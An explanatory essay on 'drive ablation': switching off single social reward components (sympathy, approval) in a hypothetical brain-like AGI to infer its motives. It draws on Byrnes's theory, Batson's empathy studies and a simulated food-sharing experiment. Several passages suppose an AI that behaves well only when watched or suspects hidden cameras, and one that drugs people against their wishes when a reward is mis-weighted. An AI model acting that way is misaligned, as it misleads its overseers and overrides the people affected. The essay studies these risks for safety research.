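# Switching off single innate drives to find out what motivates a brain-like AGI

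## What is an innate drive, and why would one switch it off?

An innate drive is a built-in mechanism that produces reward signals under certain conditions, like the mechanisms behind hunger and pain in animals. Drive ablation means switching off one innate drive in a learning agent, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged, and observing the effect on its behaviour. Neuroscientists have long reasoned in a similar way from brain damage. The agent here is a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by algorithms like the brain's, under a reward function its programmers write. If it behaves kindly, its makers will want to know which part of the reward function the kindness comes from.

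The same kind act can come from different motives. A delivery robot with a parcel for an office building finds a woman crying on the steps because she has lost her keys. The robot puts the parcel down and spends twenty minutes helping her search. Maybe her distress is unpleasant to the robot (it produces negative reward), and finding the keys would end it. Maybe the robot wants her to think well of it. Or maybe it cares about neither, and has worked out that her keys open the door it needs to get the parcel through.

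An observer who saw only those twenty minutes could not tell which motive the robot had, since all three produce the same search. In other circumstances, the robot's behavior would depend on its motive. If a side door were open, a robot that only wants to deliver its parcel would walk past her. A robot that dislikes her distress might move out of earshot if that were easy, because leaving also ends the unpleasantness. A robot that wants approval should behave best in front of a crowd, but may behave worse without one. A useful machine will do most of its work with nobody checking, so how much a long record of good deeds under observation should reassure us depends on the motive behind them.

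People's motives are also hard to infer from their behaviour. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose theory of social drives supplies most of the ideas here, gives an example in the discussion under *Social drives 1* (2025). Alice helps Bob, and later Bob helps Alice. He could do her the same favour for different reasons. Her help may have made him see her as a friend, so he now wants her to be happy. Or he may sense that if he doesn't return the favour, Alice will end up worse off for having dealt with him and will know it, and he can't stand the thought.

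People can misidentify their own motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that when he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which looks like simple fear of exposure. On a second round of introspection, he noticed that he dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and that he will contradict someone in public, knowing it will annoy them, as long as he is confident he's right. He now thinks his motive is mostly pride in being honest. The difference matters because an agent that only fears exposure will lie as soon as it finds a lie nobody can detect. If Byrnes needed two attempts to identify his own motive, an outsider who counts true statements is unlikely to identify it.

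### Rewards, drives and desires

Reinforcement learning is learning from a running score. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number for how good the present moment is, and the agent adjusts itself so as to collect more reward over time, usually with later reward counting for somewhat less. The function can have several parts. For the robot on the steps it might be

$$r = w_S\, s + w_A\, a + w_P\, p$$

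where $s$ scores how happy the people nearby seem to be, $a$ scores how well they seem to think of the robot, $p$ scores progress with the parcel, and the weights $w$ fix how much each one counts. Each term is a reward component. A robot with $w_S = w_A = 0$ could still help the woman find her keys, if that was the quickest way through the door.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be a more elaborate learner of this kind, one that builds a model of the world, considers possible actions and judges in advance how good each would be. The reward function would still be a separate part of the source code, and programmers could write whatever they liked there. He thinks that choice is by far the most important way to influence what the AGI ends up wanting.

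He sees the same arrangement in the brain, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns everything within a lifetime. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific circuitry laid down by the genes, including the innate drives. An essay on his theory in the magazine Asterisk illustrates the division with beavers and squirrels. The learning parts of their brains have much the same structure, but beavers might get reward for picking up sticks and young squirrels for attending to acorns.

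A compliment from an admired colleague feels good, even though the steering part has no concept of a colleague or a compliment. The cortex learned those concepts, and the genes could not specify in advance how it would store them. Byrnes explains this with a set of small learned predictors that sit between the two parts. Suppose the brainstem reacts innately to anything that skitters like a spider. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the reaction, such as the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement, and can then trigger the reaction by itself. This is why people get jittery when they hear that there is a spider behind them.

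This report distinguishes between reward, innate drives and desires, which ordinary speech runs together. Byrnes uses "reward" to mean a signal in the brain, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it will probably cause several reward signals in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is the circuit that produces the signal. A desire is a concept that has come, through learning, to seem good in itself because it was active just before reward arrived. Byrnes gives world peace and a nap as examples. In the robot, the drop in $r$ at the sight of tears is negative reward, the mechanism that computes it does the job of a drive, and a fondness for reuniting people with their keys, if the robot developed one, would be a desire. Switching off the drive stops the reward at once. What happens to the desire is a separate question, though Byrnes says that desires last only as long as they keep predicting reward.

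Innate drives also don't correspond neatly to everyday words. In chapter 12 of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes uses "altruism-related" drives to mean whatever innate circuitry leads people to sometimes find altruistic acts motivating, and he says we shouldn't expect one circuit per English word. So a brain may not have a single altruism drive to switch off. An artificial agent is easier to work with because its programmers define its reward components, although a component may not do what its label in the code suggests.

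The learned predictors allow a thought alone to produce reward. Someone who realises, an hour late, that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels the pleasure then, even with nobody else in the room. This undermines what would otherwise be the easiest test of the approval motive, which is to remove the audience. Byrnes thinks a person can consciously believe that no one will ever find out and still feel, viscerally, some of the reaction that goes with a chance of discovery. If a brain-like agent worked the same way, it could help a stranger in complete privacy and still be doing it for imagined approval. The act would look selfless to an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour, and that is the best single reason for interfering with the drive itself.

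### Four reward streams

Byrnes sorts the rewards people get from one another by whether we register the person who comes to mind as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us at that moment. The combinations give four streams of reward, whose names he made up.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or admired person** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they seem happy and bad when they seem to suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they seem to think well of me and bad when they seem to think ill of me |
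| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they seem to suffer and bad when they seem happy | Provocation Reward: it feels good to upset them, which makes me want to pick fights |

The names describe clusters of situations in which people get reward, and Byrnes warns against taking "Sympathy Reward" too literally. This drive gives people a reason to relieve a friend's suffering, but an equally good reason to look away from it. He is puzzled that anyone keeps looking. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, because it is pleasant to picture oneself as a compassionate person others admire. If he's right, a single kind act can depend on both drives, because the helper also needs Approval Reward to keep from turning away from the distress that Sympathy Reward makes matter.

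He would leave the two enemy streams out of an AGI, most simply by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". He isn't worried that a machine without spite would give in to bullies, since sympathy for their victims and ordinary planning are enough to fight them. But on his account, people read others' feelings with predictors trained on their own, so leaving out a major emotion could make those predictions worse. An AGI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training. In an ablation experiment, removing spite might make an agent worse at recognising feelings and so less helpful, and a careless experimenter would conclude that spite had been the source of its kindness.

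All of this rests on Byrnes's hypothesis that the four streams come from a "compassion / spite circuit", a handful of connected neuron groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with Sympathy and Approval Reward both coming from the same circuitry. Nobody has identified those groups, so a neuroscientist who wanted to silence the circuit in an animal would not know which neurons to target. Byrnes expects the friend-or-enemy setting to involve two groups that inhibit each other, by analogy with hunger and fullness. He says he doesn't know where they are, but guesses the medial hypothalamus.

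### What a removal can show

An alternative to switching off a drive is to run an ordinary psychology experiment. A commenter on *Social drives 1* suggested several, including one on guilt that would vary whether anyone could discover the wrongdoing and whether the wrongdoer could make up for it. Byrnes worked through the example of a child who has broken another child's toy at a party. Either a camera recorded it or nobody saw and fifty other children were there, and the toy may or may not be fixable. He agreed that, if there was a recording, the child would probably be most likely to repair the toy if it was fixable and most likely to make a show of berating himself if it wasn't. But he doubted that this result would, or should, convince a sceptic of any particular theory of what underlies the behaviour.

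Byrnes complains that he could explain almost any outcome of such a study after the fact, because nobody knows what the subject is thinking at the crucial moment and too many steps separate the measurement from the drive. This is partly less of a problem with an artificial agent, because a programmer who sets $w_S$ to zero knows which component is gone and doesn't have to infer it from a facial expression. But the agent's thoughts may be just as hard to read, and a loose enough theory can fit the result of an ablation as easily as the result of a questionnaire. Byrnes also points out that an experiment needs at least two plausible hypotheses to choose between and that he rarely has more than one, though the robot on the steps is an easier case in that respect.

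The reasoning comes from lesion studies, in which researchers infer what part of a nervous system does from the effects of damaging or silencing it. Dental anesthesia has a similar effect, though mild and temporary. Many people have bitten a numb cheek while eating after a dental visit, which shows that feeling in the cheek normally helps prevent such bites.

Drive ablation applies this to a source of reward. Suppose a woman takes a drug that removes her hunger and (unrealistically) does nothing else. She stops visiting the fridge at midnight but still joins her colleagues for lunch. Hunger motivated the midnight visits, but something else, perhaps company or habit, is enough to bring her to lunch.

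A drive is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if it is enough to produce the behaviour in the given circumstances. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but does not usually start one by itself. A baby's crying is sufficient to wake its parents but not necessary, since an alarm clock would also wake them. Removing one drive tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, an experimenter has to keep it and remove the other candidates. If the robot still helps people after losing Sympathy Reward, sympathy was not necessary for its helping, but it may still have been sufficient, as Approval Reward may be too.

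If the helping stops instead, the experimenter still has to rule out that the removal simply made the agent worse at everything difficult. A tired person may lose at chess but still be able to tie her shoes, even though fatigue doesn't target chess specifically. The standard remedy is a *double dissociation*, in which removing one drive impairs one behavior but spares another, and removing a second drive does the reverse. For the robot, removing Sympathy Reward would have to reduce, say, its concern for people who can never learn who helped them, while leaving its pursuit of compliments intact, and removing Approval Reward would have to have the opposite effect. General weakness couldn't easily explain both results, so the two behaviors would have to depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

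Some drives are poor candidates for removal. In the third chapter of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes separates drives that general intelligence may require, such as curiosity, from other human drives, such as a drive to be kind to one's friends. An agent that never learned much because it lacked curiosity would also be a poor helper, but its failure would reveal very little about kindness.

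### Where the idea stands

Byrnes considers the division into a learning and a steering part rock-solid, but calls the specific social circuits much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as far from validated in its details. It cites some encouraging evidence from 2023, when Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for a lot of specialised innate machinery. This finding fits the two-part division but offers no particular support for a circuit behind compassion.

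An engineer who has written a sympathy component into an agent can remove it whether or not human brains contain anything similar, so drive ablation in a machine doesn't depend on the neuroscience being right. The neuroscience is supposed to suggest which components are worth writing, and what people with stronger or weaker versions of them are like. In his next project, Byrnes wants to reconcile the research on human personality with his belief that people differ largely because their innate drives differ in strength. Such differences are a kind of natural experiment, though a less controlled one than an ablation, since people who differ in one drive will usually differ in much else.

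Nobody appears to have published a protocol for the whole procedure on a brain-like agent, and no such agent exists. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says his proposals are very far short of a finished plan, which would list its assumptions and include protocols for testing each one. He does not yet have those protocols.

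## How would the experiment be set up?

The simplest version compares robots that are alike except for one drive. The robot on the steps had the reward function $r = w_S s + w_A a + w_P p$, with terms for sympathy, approval and the parcel. An engineer could train one robot with all three terms, another with $w_S = 0$, another with $w_A = 0$ and a fourth with neither social term, then count how often each stops to help someone. Byrnes hasn't written a protocol for this, but his account of the drives implies requirements for one, some of them awkward.

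### What to cut

To switch off the robot's sympathy, the engineer should cut the connection between recognising tears and the reward, so that the robot can still see that the woman is crying. If the engineer deleted the software that recognises tears, the robot would walk past because it didn't know anything was wrong, and we would learn nothing about its motives. After making the cut, the engineer should check that the robot can still tell a crying face from a laughing one.

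With a reward function made of separate terms, this takes one changed number. It is harder in the circuit that Byrnes proposes for the brain, where Sympathy and Approval Reward have no separate terms. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he builds both out of the same few signals. One registers that the agent has a person in mind, and another estimates how pleased or displeased that person seems. The friend-or-enemy setting decides whether their pleasure counts as good or bad. A brief jump in arousal on recognising someone, which tracks how much seems to be at stake, strengthens or weakens the reaction. (Byrnes sees both his neighbour and his boss as friends, but he reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel.) Roughly, and with a good deal of simplification,

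$$r_{\text{social}} = g\,f\,u\,e$$

where $g$ is 1 while the agent has a person in mind and 0 otherwise, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, $u$ is arousal and $e$ is how pleased the person seems.

Byrnes derives Approval Reward from this formula even though it has no term for whether that person is thinking about the agent. The circuit fires strongly at moments like eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with you is nearly always thinking about you. An agent that gets reward when Zoe seems pleased will therefore often get reward when Zoe seems pleased with the agent, and will learn to want that.

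To switch off one stream, the engineer has to add what the circuit lacks, a signal $m$ that is 1 when the other person is thinking about the agent and 0 when they aren't:

$$r_{\text{social}} = g\,f\,u\,e\,\big[\,w_S(1-m) + w_A\,m\,\big]$$

If both weights are 1, the bracket equals 1 for any $m$, and the circuit is the same as the original. Setting $w_A$ to zero removes the reward only at the moments when the other person is thinking about the agent. A detector for $m$ will make mistakes. If it misses a tenth of those moments, the agent that is supposed to lack Approval Reward will keep about a tenth of it.

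Even a perfect detector would produce an odd result. Suppose the woman on the steps looks up and asks the robot for help. She is now thinking about the robot, so $m = 1$, and a robot without Approval Reward stops caring about her distress, although she is just as miserable as before. This robot would be kind to people who hadn't noticed it but indifferent to anyone who asked it for help. Most of us would say it had lost more than a concern for its reputation.

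The engineer could instead divide the streams by what the feeling is about, so that the woman's misery over her keys always falls under sympathy and only her opinion of the robot falls under approval. This division is closer to what most people mean by the two motives, and it is how $s$ and $a$ work in the simple robot. But it requires a signal for what the woman's feeling is about, which the steering part in Byrnes's theory lacks. The engineer should choose a division before seeing any results, because the same robot could look selfless under one and vain under the other.

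Experience might separate the streams without a gate. Byrnes has noticed that some people seem much more driven by compassion than by the wish to be admired, and others the reverse, which is odd if one circuit produces both. He thinks the circuit fires in different circumstances for different people. He imagines someone called Phoebe, who barely reacts to a distant voice but reliably reacts to eye contact. She gets most of her social reward while somebody is thinking about her, so her wish to be liked becomes strong relative to her compassion.

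An engineer could also withhold Approval Reward by raising a robot only on videos. Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that watching a lot of YouTube can give an AGI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since the people in the videos don't know it exists. But the robot would also lack practice with living people, so if it turned out unhelpful, the engineer couldn't tell whether the cause was the missing approval or the missing practice.

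He also notes that programmers could choose whose approval an AGI cares about by having software recognise particular people on video. This would allow a comparison within a single robot. Suppose the robot is built to care about the approval of the day staff but not the night staff. If it is friendly only to the day staff, it is probably motivated by approval. If it is friendly to everybody, the result is harder to interpret, since it may have learned to be friendly with the day staff and carried the habit over.

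### Imagined people

The robot can get reward from a thought, so switching off the drive must also remove the reward it produces from thoughts about people who aren't present. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains why brains would have evolved this way. If the reward function could react only to a spider in plain view, someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better, and would eventually learn not to worry about spiders out of sight. Sympathy works the same way, so it is unpleasant to believe that a friend in another city is unhappy.

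Disconnecting the robot's face-reading camera from its reward function removes only the innate trigger. The learned predictors already connect certain thoughts with other people's distress, and they can keep producing the reward without the camera. The engineer therefore has to make the cut after the point where the innate and learned routes join. A log of every reward the robot receives would show whether any sympathy reward was still getting through, for instance while the robot was alone in a lift.

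The gate is harder to implement for imagined people. A camera can detect eye contact, but it can't detect whether the robot is picturing a colleague who is thinking about it, so the engineer would have to read $m$ out of the robot's learned model of the world. Byrnes considers something similar for emotions, where the AGI would watch people until it had formed concepts for their feelings, and programmers would then find and label those concepts. He leans towards this approach but hasn't resolved his worry about how to keep the labels accurate as the AGI goes on learning. Until someone can read $m$ reliably, switching off the whole circuit is a cleaner experiment than switching off half of it, although it can't separate the effects of sympathy from those of approval.

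Byrnes lists five reasons people may not feel sympathy, which suggest other possible ablations. You may not be thinking about the other person, or you may not see them as a person; either sets $g$ to zero in the formula. You may see them as an enemy, which makes $f$ negative, or as unimportant, which lowers $u$. Or you may falsely believe they're doing fine, which changes $e$. Most of these make poor ablations. A robot with $g$ stuck at zero might lose every other reaction that depends on noticing people, and one with $f$ stuck at a negative value would enjoy people's misfortunes.

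Since sympathy is also a reason to look away, a robot could learn to cause these failures itself. If an intact robot has learned to look away whenever somebody cries, it receives hardly any Sympathy Reward, and setting $w_S$ to zero will hardly change how often it helps. The engineer might conclude that the drive was weak when it was strong enough to make the robot look away. The reward log helps here as well, since it would show how much Sympathy Reward the intact robot was getting.

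### How much to cut

Lowering a weight in steps and plotting the helping rate against it, as pharmacologists do with drug doses, is usually more informative than setting the weight to zero. Suppose that finding the keys would relieve the woman by 10 points, delaying the parcel would subtract 4, and approval plays no part. The robot then helps whenever $10\,w_S > 4$. Cutting $w_S$ from 1 to 0.5 makes no difference, but cutting it to 0.3 ends the helping. An engineer who tested only 0.5 in this situation would wrongly conclude that sympathy didn't matter. Across many situations with different penalties for delay, the helping rate would fall gradually as $w_S$ was lowered.

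The engineer should also try raising the weight on the Sympathy Reward. Byrnes argues that a Sympathy Reward that is too weak does nothing, while an arbitrarily strong one produces an agent that ruthlessly maximises pleasure, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He expects a useful range in between but doesn't know where it is. At high weights the robot might help more and more people who don't want its help, so she needs to count wanted and unwanted help separately.

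Experimenters could also make $w_S$ negative, so that the robot gets reward from other people's unhappiness. General damage could make a robot worse at finding keys, but it wouldn't normally make it hide them. If the robot hides them after the sign is flipped, the sympathy signal can steer its behaviour. That still doesn't show that the intact robot helped out of sympathy, because it may have helped to get compliments. Experimenters should run this test only in simulation.

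In Byrnes's circuit, the engineer can also clamp a setting, or hold it at one value regardless of what happens. Clamping $f$ at "friend" shows how much of an agent's unkindness comes from classing people as enemies. Clamping it at zero switches off both sympathy and approval. Holding $u$ constant makes the cleaner's mood count as much as the director's. If the robot helped directors more often than cleaners before $u$ was clamped, but not afterwards, unequal arousal was probably the reason.

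Removing one term also increases the others' share of the reward. If the three terms contributed equally, removing sympathy raises the share of each remaining term from a third to a half. An agent that simply maximises the sum still makes the same trade-off between compliments and parcels, because $w_A/w_P$ hasn't changed. But its decisions can change where sympathy used to outweigh something else. If the robot's colleagues find the crying woman ridiculous, approval may give it a reason to ignore her, which sympathy no longer opposes. Byrnes describes the reverse case in people. Sympathy gives us some reason to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against their wishes, but Approval Reward usually stops us, so if a robot started drugging people after losing Approval Reward, it would be acting out of sympathy.

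Removing sympathy can also magnify the other reward terms, because many learning programs rescale their reward so that it always varies by about the same amount. Suppose sympathy, approval and the parcel vary independently, with variances of 4, 4 and 1. The total has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. Without sympathy, the variance is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the program magnifies the two remaining terms by about 34 percent ($3/2.24 \approx 1.34$). The engineer can prevent this by fixing the rescaling factor at the intact robot's value. She can also leave sympathy unchanged in another robot and raise the other two weights by 34 percent. If that robot also stops helping, the change in relative weight may explain what looked like an effect of removing sympathy.

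### When to cut

If the robot never has Sympathy Reward during training, the experiment tests whether the drive is necessary for *learning* to help. A robot trained this way might still become helpful for another reason, such as praise from people.

The engineer can also let an intact robot finish learning, freeze everything it has learned and then remove the drive, to test whether the drive still directly affects the robot's choices. This test would be pointless for many current reinforcement learners. Reward shapes them during training, but once trained they choose actions based on what they observe, without using the reward, so switching off sympathy can't change their behavior, however important it was earlier. In a brain-like agent, by contrast, thinking about a plan can itself produce reward. Without sympathy, the thought of the woman reunited with her keys might immediately lose some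 of its appeal. Any remaining appeal would come from desires the robot had already acquired or from its other drives.

Finally, she can remove the drive from a trained robot and let it go on learning. This tests whether the helping still needs the drive. A habit can take a while to fade, so she would have to keep measuring the helping for weeks, because a single measurement on the first day could look just like the result from the frozen robot.

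### Controls

The intact robot is the obvious comparison, but it differs from the robot without sympathy in more than its motives. Its total reward has a different average and varies more, and either difference could affect how well it learns. To deal with this, the engineer can record $s$ from an intact robot for a thousand hours, cut the recording into one-minute pieces and put them in random order. Every value is still there, so the mean and the variance are the same, but the signal no longer has anything to do with who is happy at the time. (Shuffling whole minutes keeps most of the signal's natural rise and fall.)

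She then trains a robot on the shuffled recording instead of the real signal. If it helps as rarely as the robot with $w_S = 0$, the helping probably depended on the link between reward and other people's happiness, not on the amount of reward. But the shuffled signal is also noise, which can make anything harder to learn, so she also needs a sham ablation. In this version, the robot keeps the real signal, and the shuffled one is added to it with the average subtracted. This disturbs the reward by the same amount without removing any information about sympathy. If this robot stops helping too, the noise alone could account for the result.

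Another robot should lose a drive unrelated to people, such as a reward for keeping its battery charged. Preferably, this drive should have contributed about as much to the variation in reward as sympathy did. If that robot also becomes less helpful, helping may be the first behavior to suffer when anything is wrong. The engineer can also test skill directly by putting the parcel behind a locked door and letting the robot without sympathy search for the key. If it searches as well as before, it still knows how to search.

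The last control is to restore the drive. If the robot starts helping again within minutes, it had probably kept the skill and lacked only the motive. If helping takes as long to return as it first took to learn, removing the drive took away much more than the motive.

### How many robots

The engineer needs many independently trained robots in each group, because two robots with the same reward function can start from different random settings, meet different people in their first week and end up with different habits. When she works out how certain the result is, she should treat each robot, rather than each test scene, as one data point. She could learn a lot about one robot from a thousand scenes, but not much about its reward function.

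Suppose helping rates among identically built robots have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With ten robots in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is $12\sqrt{2/10}$, or about 5.4 points, so a real difference of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With forty robots in each group, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points.

If the engineer removes sympathy after training, she can copy a finished robot exactly, remove sympathy from one copy and leave the other alone, which no animal experiment can do. Any difference in how the two behave then comes from the removal or from chance events during the test. She still needs to repeat the comparison with many different robots, because the first one may have been unusual. If she removes sympathy before training, she can get part of the same benefit by starting both robots in each pair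 from the same random settings in the same simulated building, although the two will diverge once they begin to act differently.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the robot finds a bunch of keys in a corridor and can make a detour to leave them at the front desk, where the owner will collect them without learning who found them. A colleague is watching in half of the scenes, and the corridor is empty in the other half. The table shows the percentage of watched scenes, then of unwatched scenes, in which the robot makes the detour. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that a working motive leads the robot to help in 90 percent of scenes, that imagined approval alone leads it to help in 50 percent, and that 10 percent of detours happen for no social reason.

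| Source of the helping | Intact | Sympathy off | Approval off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy alone | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 |
| Approval from a real audience | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Approval, real or imagined | 90 / 50 | 90 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Either drive is enough | 90 / 90 | 90 / 50 | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 |
| Both drives are necessary | 90 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
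| Neither (the detour suits the delivery) | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| **Invented result** | **91 / 88** | **86 / 47** | **74 / 75** | **12 / 11** |

The intact robot's behaviour fits three of the six explanations equally well. Whether sympathy alone drives the helping, either drive is enough, or neither drive is responsible, the prediction is 90 percent with or without an audience. If imagined approval were as strong as real approval, two more explanations would fit, one in which the robot helps for approval, real or imagined, and one in which both drives are necessary. Removing the drives helps distinguish these explanations. In the invented result, the robot without sympathy helps almost as often as before when somebody is watching, but only about half as often when nobody is. The robot without approval helps somewhat less than before, and equally often whether or not anyone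 is watching. With both drives removed, the robot hardly ever helps. This pattern is closest to the row in which either drive is enough.

In the table, the robot with no sympathy and no audience helps 47 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the robot with neither sympathy nor a desire for approval. The 36-point difference has to come from a desire for approval that operates without a real observer. An ordinary experiment on the intact robot would have counted that helping as selfless.

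If the engineer had tested only with a colleague present, she would have found that removing sympathy lowered the score by 5 points and concluded that sympathy was almost irrelevant. Removing approval lowered it by 17, but removing both lowered it by 79, far more than the sum of 22. Each drive made up for the loss of the other, so adding up the single removals doesn't accurately measure what each one contributes.

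All of this depends on the robot believing that the corridor is empty. A capable robot might suspect a hidden camera even when the engineer considers the robot unwatched.

### Changing the situation instead of the drive

Psychologists can't set a person's sympathy to zero, so they change the situation and see whether the person helps more or less. C. Daniel Batson ran the best-known experiments of this kind to find out whether people who feel empathy help in order to relieve the other person's suffering or to end their own discomfort at seeing it.

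*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes an experiment by Batson and his colleagues in which women watched on a monitor as a fictional woman called Elaine seemed to receive painful electric shocks. The experimenters told some of the women that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which was meant to make them feel empathy for her, and told others that she was very different. The women then learned that Elaine was unusually sensitive to the shocks, and the experimenters asked each of them to take her place. They told half of the women that if they refused they would have to keep watching, and the other half that they could leave.

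In-Mind's *Altruism* spells out the logic. Someone who wants to end her own discomfort should help less when she can leave, because leaving is cheaper and works just as well. For someone who wants Elaine to stop suffering, leaving achieves nothing, so an easy exit shouldn't reduce her helping. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions who helped:

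| | Hard to leave | Easy to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine is different** | 64% | 18% |
| **Elaine is similar** | 82% | 91% |

When Elaine was different, most of the women helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, but few did if they could leave. When she was similar, being able to leave made little difference. The percentages are consistent with eleven women in each group, so the gap between 82% and 91% would be one person, and the gap between 64% and 18% would be five. That is thin evidence by itself, but In-Mind reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, called the support for genuinely altruistic motivation "impressive". They were defending Batson's own hypothesis, though in their subtitle they argue for several prosocial motives, which leaves room for selfish ones too.

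A woman can leave the room and still have Elaine on her mind. Byrnes's theory strengthens this objection, since it implies that the thought of Elaine would still be unpleasant outside. Later experimenters varied how easily people expected to escape *psychologically*, and those who felt empathy helped more even when that kind of escape was easy. In other experiments, nobody could think badly of a person who refused, and people who reported more empathy still offered more help. This counts against fear of disapproval as the whole explanation, but even a participant who is promised anonymity may still picture what her mother would think of her.

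Ablation could remove the effects of both real and imagined approval, provided that it also applies to the AGI's thoughts. It also gives the engineer more certainty about what she has changed than a psychologist has. Telling a participant that Elaine shares her interests may increase her empathy for Elaine, but it may also make Elaine seem like one of her own group or better company. Psychologists also can't raise children who lack sympathy to see whether they learn to help anyway.

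Batson's open door gives the intact robot an easy way to leave, which can show which of two desires it has. It might want the woman on the steps to be all right, or it might want to stop seeing her cry. Ablation can't distinguish the two, because both could grow out of the same Sympathy Reward, and a robot that never had the drive would probably develop neither.

The two methods work best together. The engineer can run each of the four robots with the door open or shut, and watched or unwatched, which makes sixteen conditions. Some of these conditions also test whether the ablation worked. A robot without Sympathy Reward shouldn't care whether it can get away from the crying, because the crying no longer bothers it. If it still helps less when the door is open, and not just because the open door lets it deliver the parcel faster, the engineer should look for sympathy that she failed to remove.

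## What happened when social rewards were removed from small artificial agents?

Yoshida and Man (2025) ran a miniature version of the four-robot experiment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They rewarded simple simulated agents for keeping their own energy at a healthy level, and rewarded some of them for a partner's energy as well. Only the agents also rewarded for a partner's energy learned to share food. Researchers at DeepMind have run a related experiment with a reward for reputation. That reward somewhat resembles Byrnes's Approval Reward, but the experiment is a less direct test.

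### Passing food to a partner

Yoshida and Man took their first task from Frans de Waal's experiments with brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simulation, the Possessor has the food and the Partner can't reach it. Each agent has either High or Low energy. At every step, a High agent has a 10 percent chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The Partner can't act, so it can't return the favour. If either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low, the episode ends and a new one begins.

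The reward at each step is the amount by which the Possessor's deficit has just fallen:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant and $D$ is the deficit, which is about 0.05 at High energy and 3.0 at Low. (Yoshida and Man call $D$ itself the "drive", but it is a quantity, like how hungry someone is, and not an innate drive.) A selfish Possessor has only its own deficit. For the others, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's:

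$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The 0.5 has the same function as the sympathy weight $w_S$ in the robot. The researchers also varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy, which made four conditions, and trained 20 agents in each.

| | Partner's deficit doesn't count | Partner's deficit counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't see the Partner's energy** | "None": rarely passes food | "Affective": passes often, whether or not the Partner needs it |
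| **Sees the Partner's energy** | "Cognitive": no sharing | "Full": passes mainly when the Partner is Low |

The comparison along the bottom row is a drive ablation done before training. The cognitive agent has the same information as the full agent and lacks only the reward, so ignorance of the Partner's hunger can't explain its failure to share. The affective agent has the reward but can't see when the Partner is hungry, so it overfeeds the Partner to be safe.

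Yoshida and Man counted how often each Possessor passed food while the Partner was Low. On that measure, the affective agents looked much like the selfish ones, probably because the affective agents' Partners were hardly ever Low. An experimenter who counted only help given to hungry Partners would have wrongly concluded that the affective agents were no kinder.

The main measure is how long both agents survive, but in this world long survival is weak evidence that an agent has learned to help. A Possessor with no motive at all, choosing between eating and passing by coin toss, would usually keep both agents alive for a very long time. A hungry Partner would have an even chance of getting food at every step, and would go hungry ten times in a row only about once in a thousand times. Short survival is good evidence that the Possessor has learned not to help. If it only ever eats, a Partner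 that starts at High drops to Low after ten steps on average, and the episode ends about ten steps later. The full agents' habit of passing at the right moment is more convincing evidence of learning to help, because random choices wouldn't produce it.

Yoshida and Man compared only weights of 0 and 0.5, so their results don't show how much sympathy is enough. A rough calculation suggests that much less than 0.5 would be. Suppose the Possessor is High, sees that the Partner is Low, and looks one step ahead. Passing reduces the Partner's deficit by 2.94, which is worth $2.94\,w$ to the Possessor, but carries a 10 percent risk that the Possessor loses 2.94 itself. Passing therefore has a positive expected value if $w$ is greater than 0.1, so lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 might change nothing.

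### Did the selfish agents have a reason to share?

The episode ends when the Partner starves, which could be a problem for the whole experiment. If the Possessor loses something when that happens, it has a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, just as a robot might find a stranger's keys because they open a door the robot needs to get through.

Yoshida and Man argue that sharing never benefits a selfish Possessor. Passing food risks a drop from High to Low and eating doesn't, so eating is always better for its own energy. They compare the two actions step by step and don't mention the end of the episode, but their conclusion still holds because of the reward they chose. The Possessor gets reward only when its deficit falls, and at High the deficit is already as low as it can go. A selfish Possessor that keeps eating stays at High and gets zero reward at every step from then on, so it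 loses no reward if the Partner starves and the episode stops.

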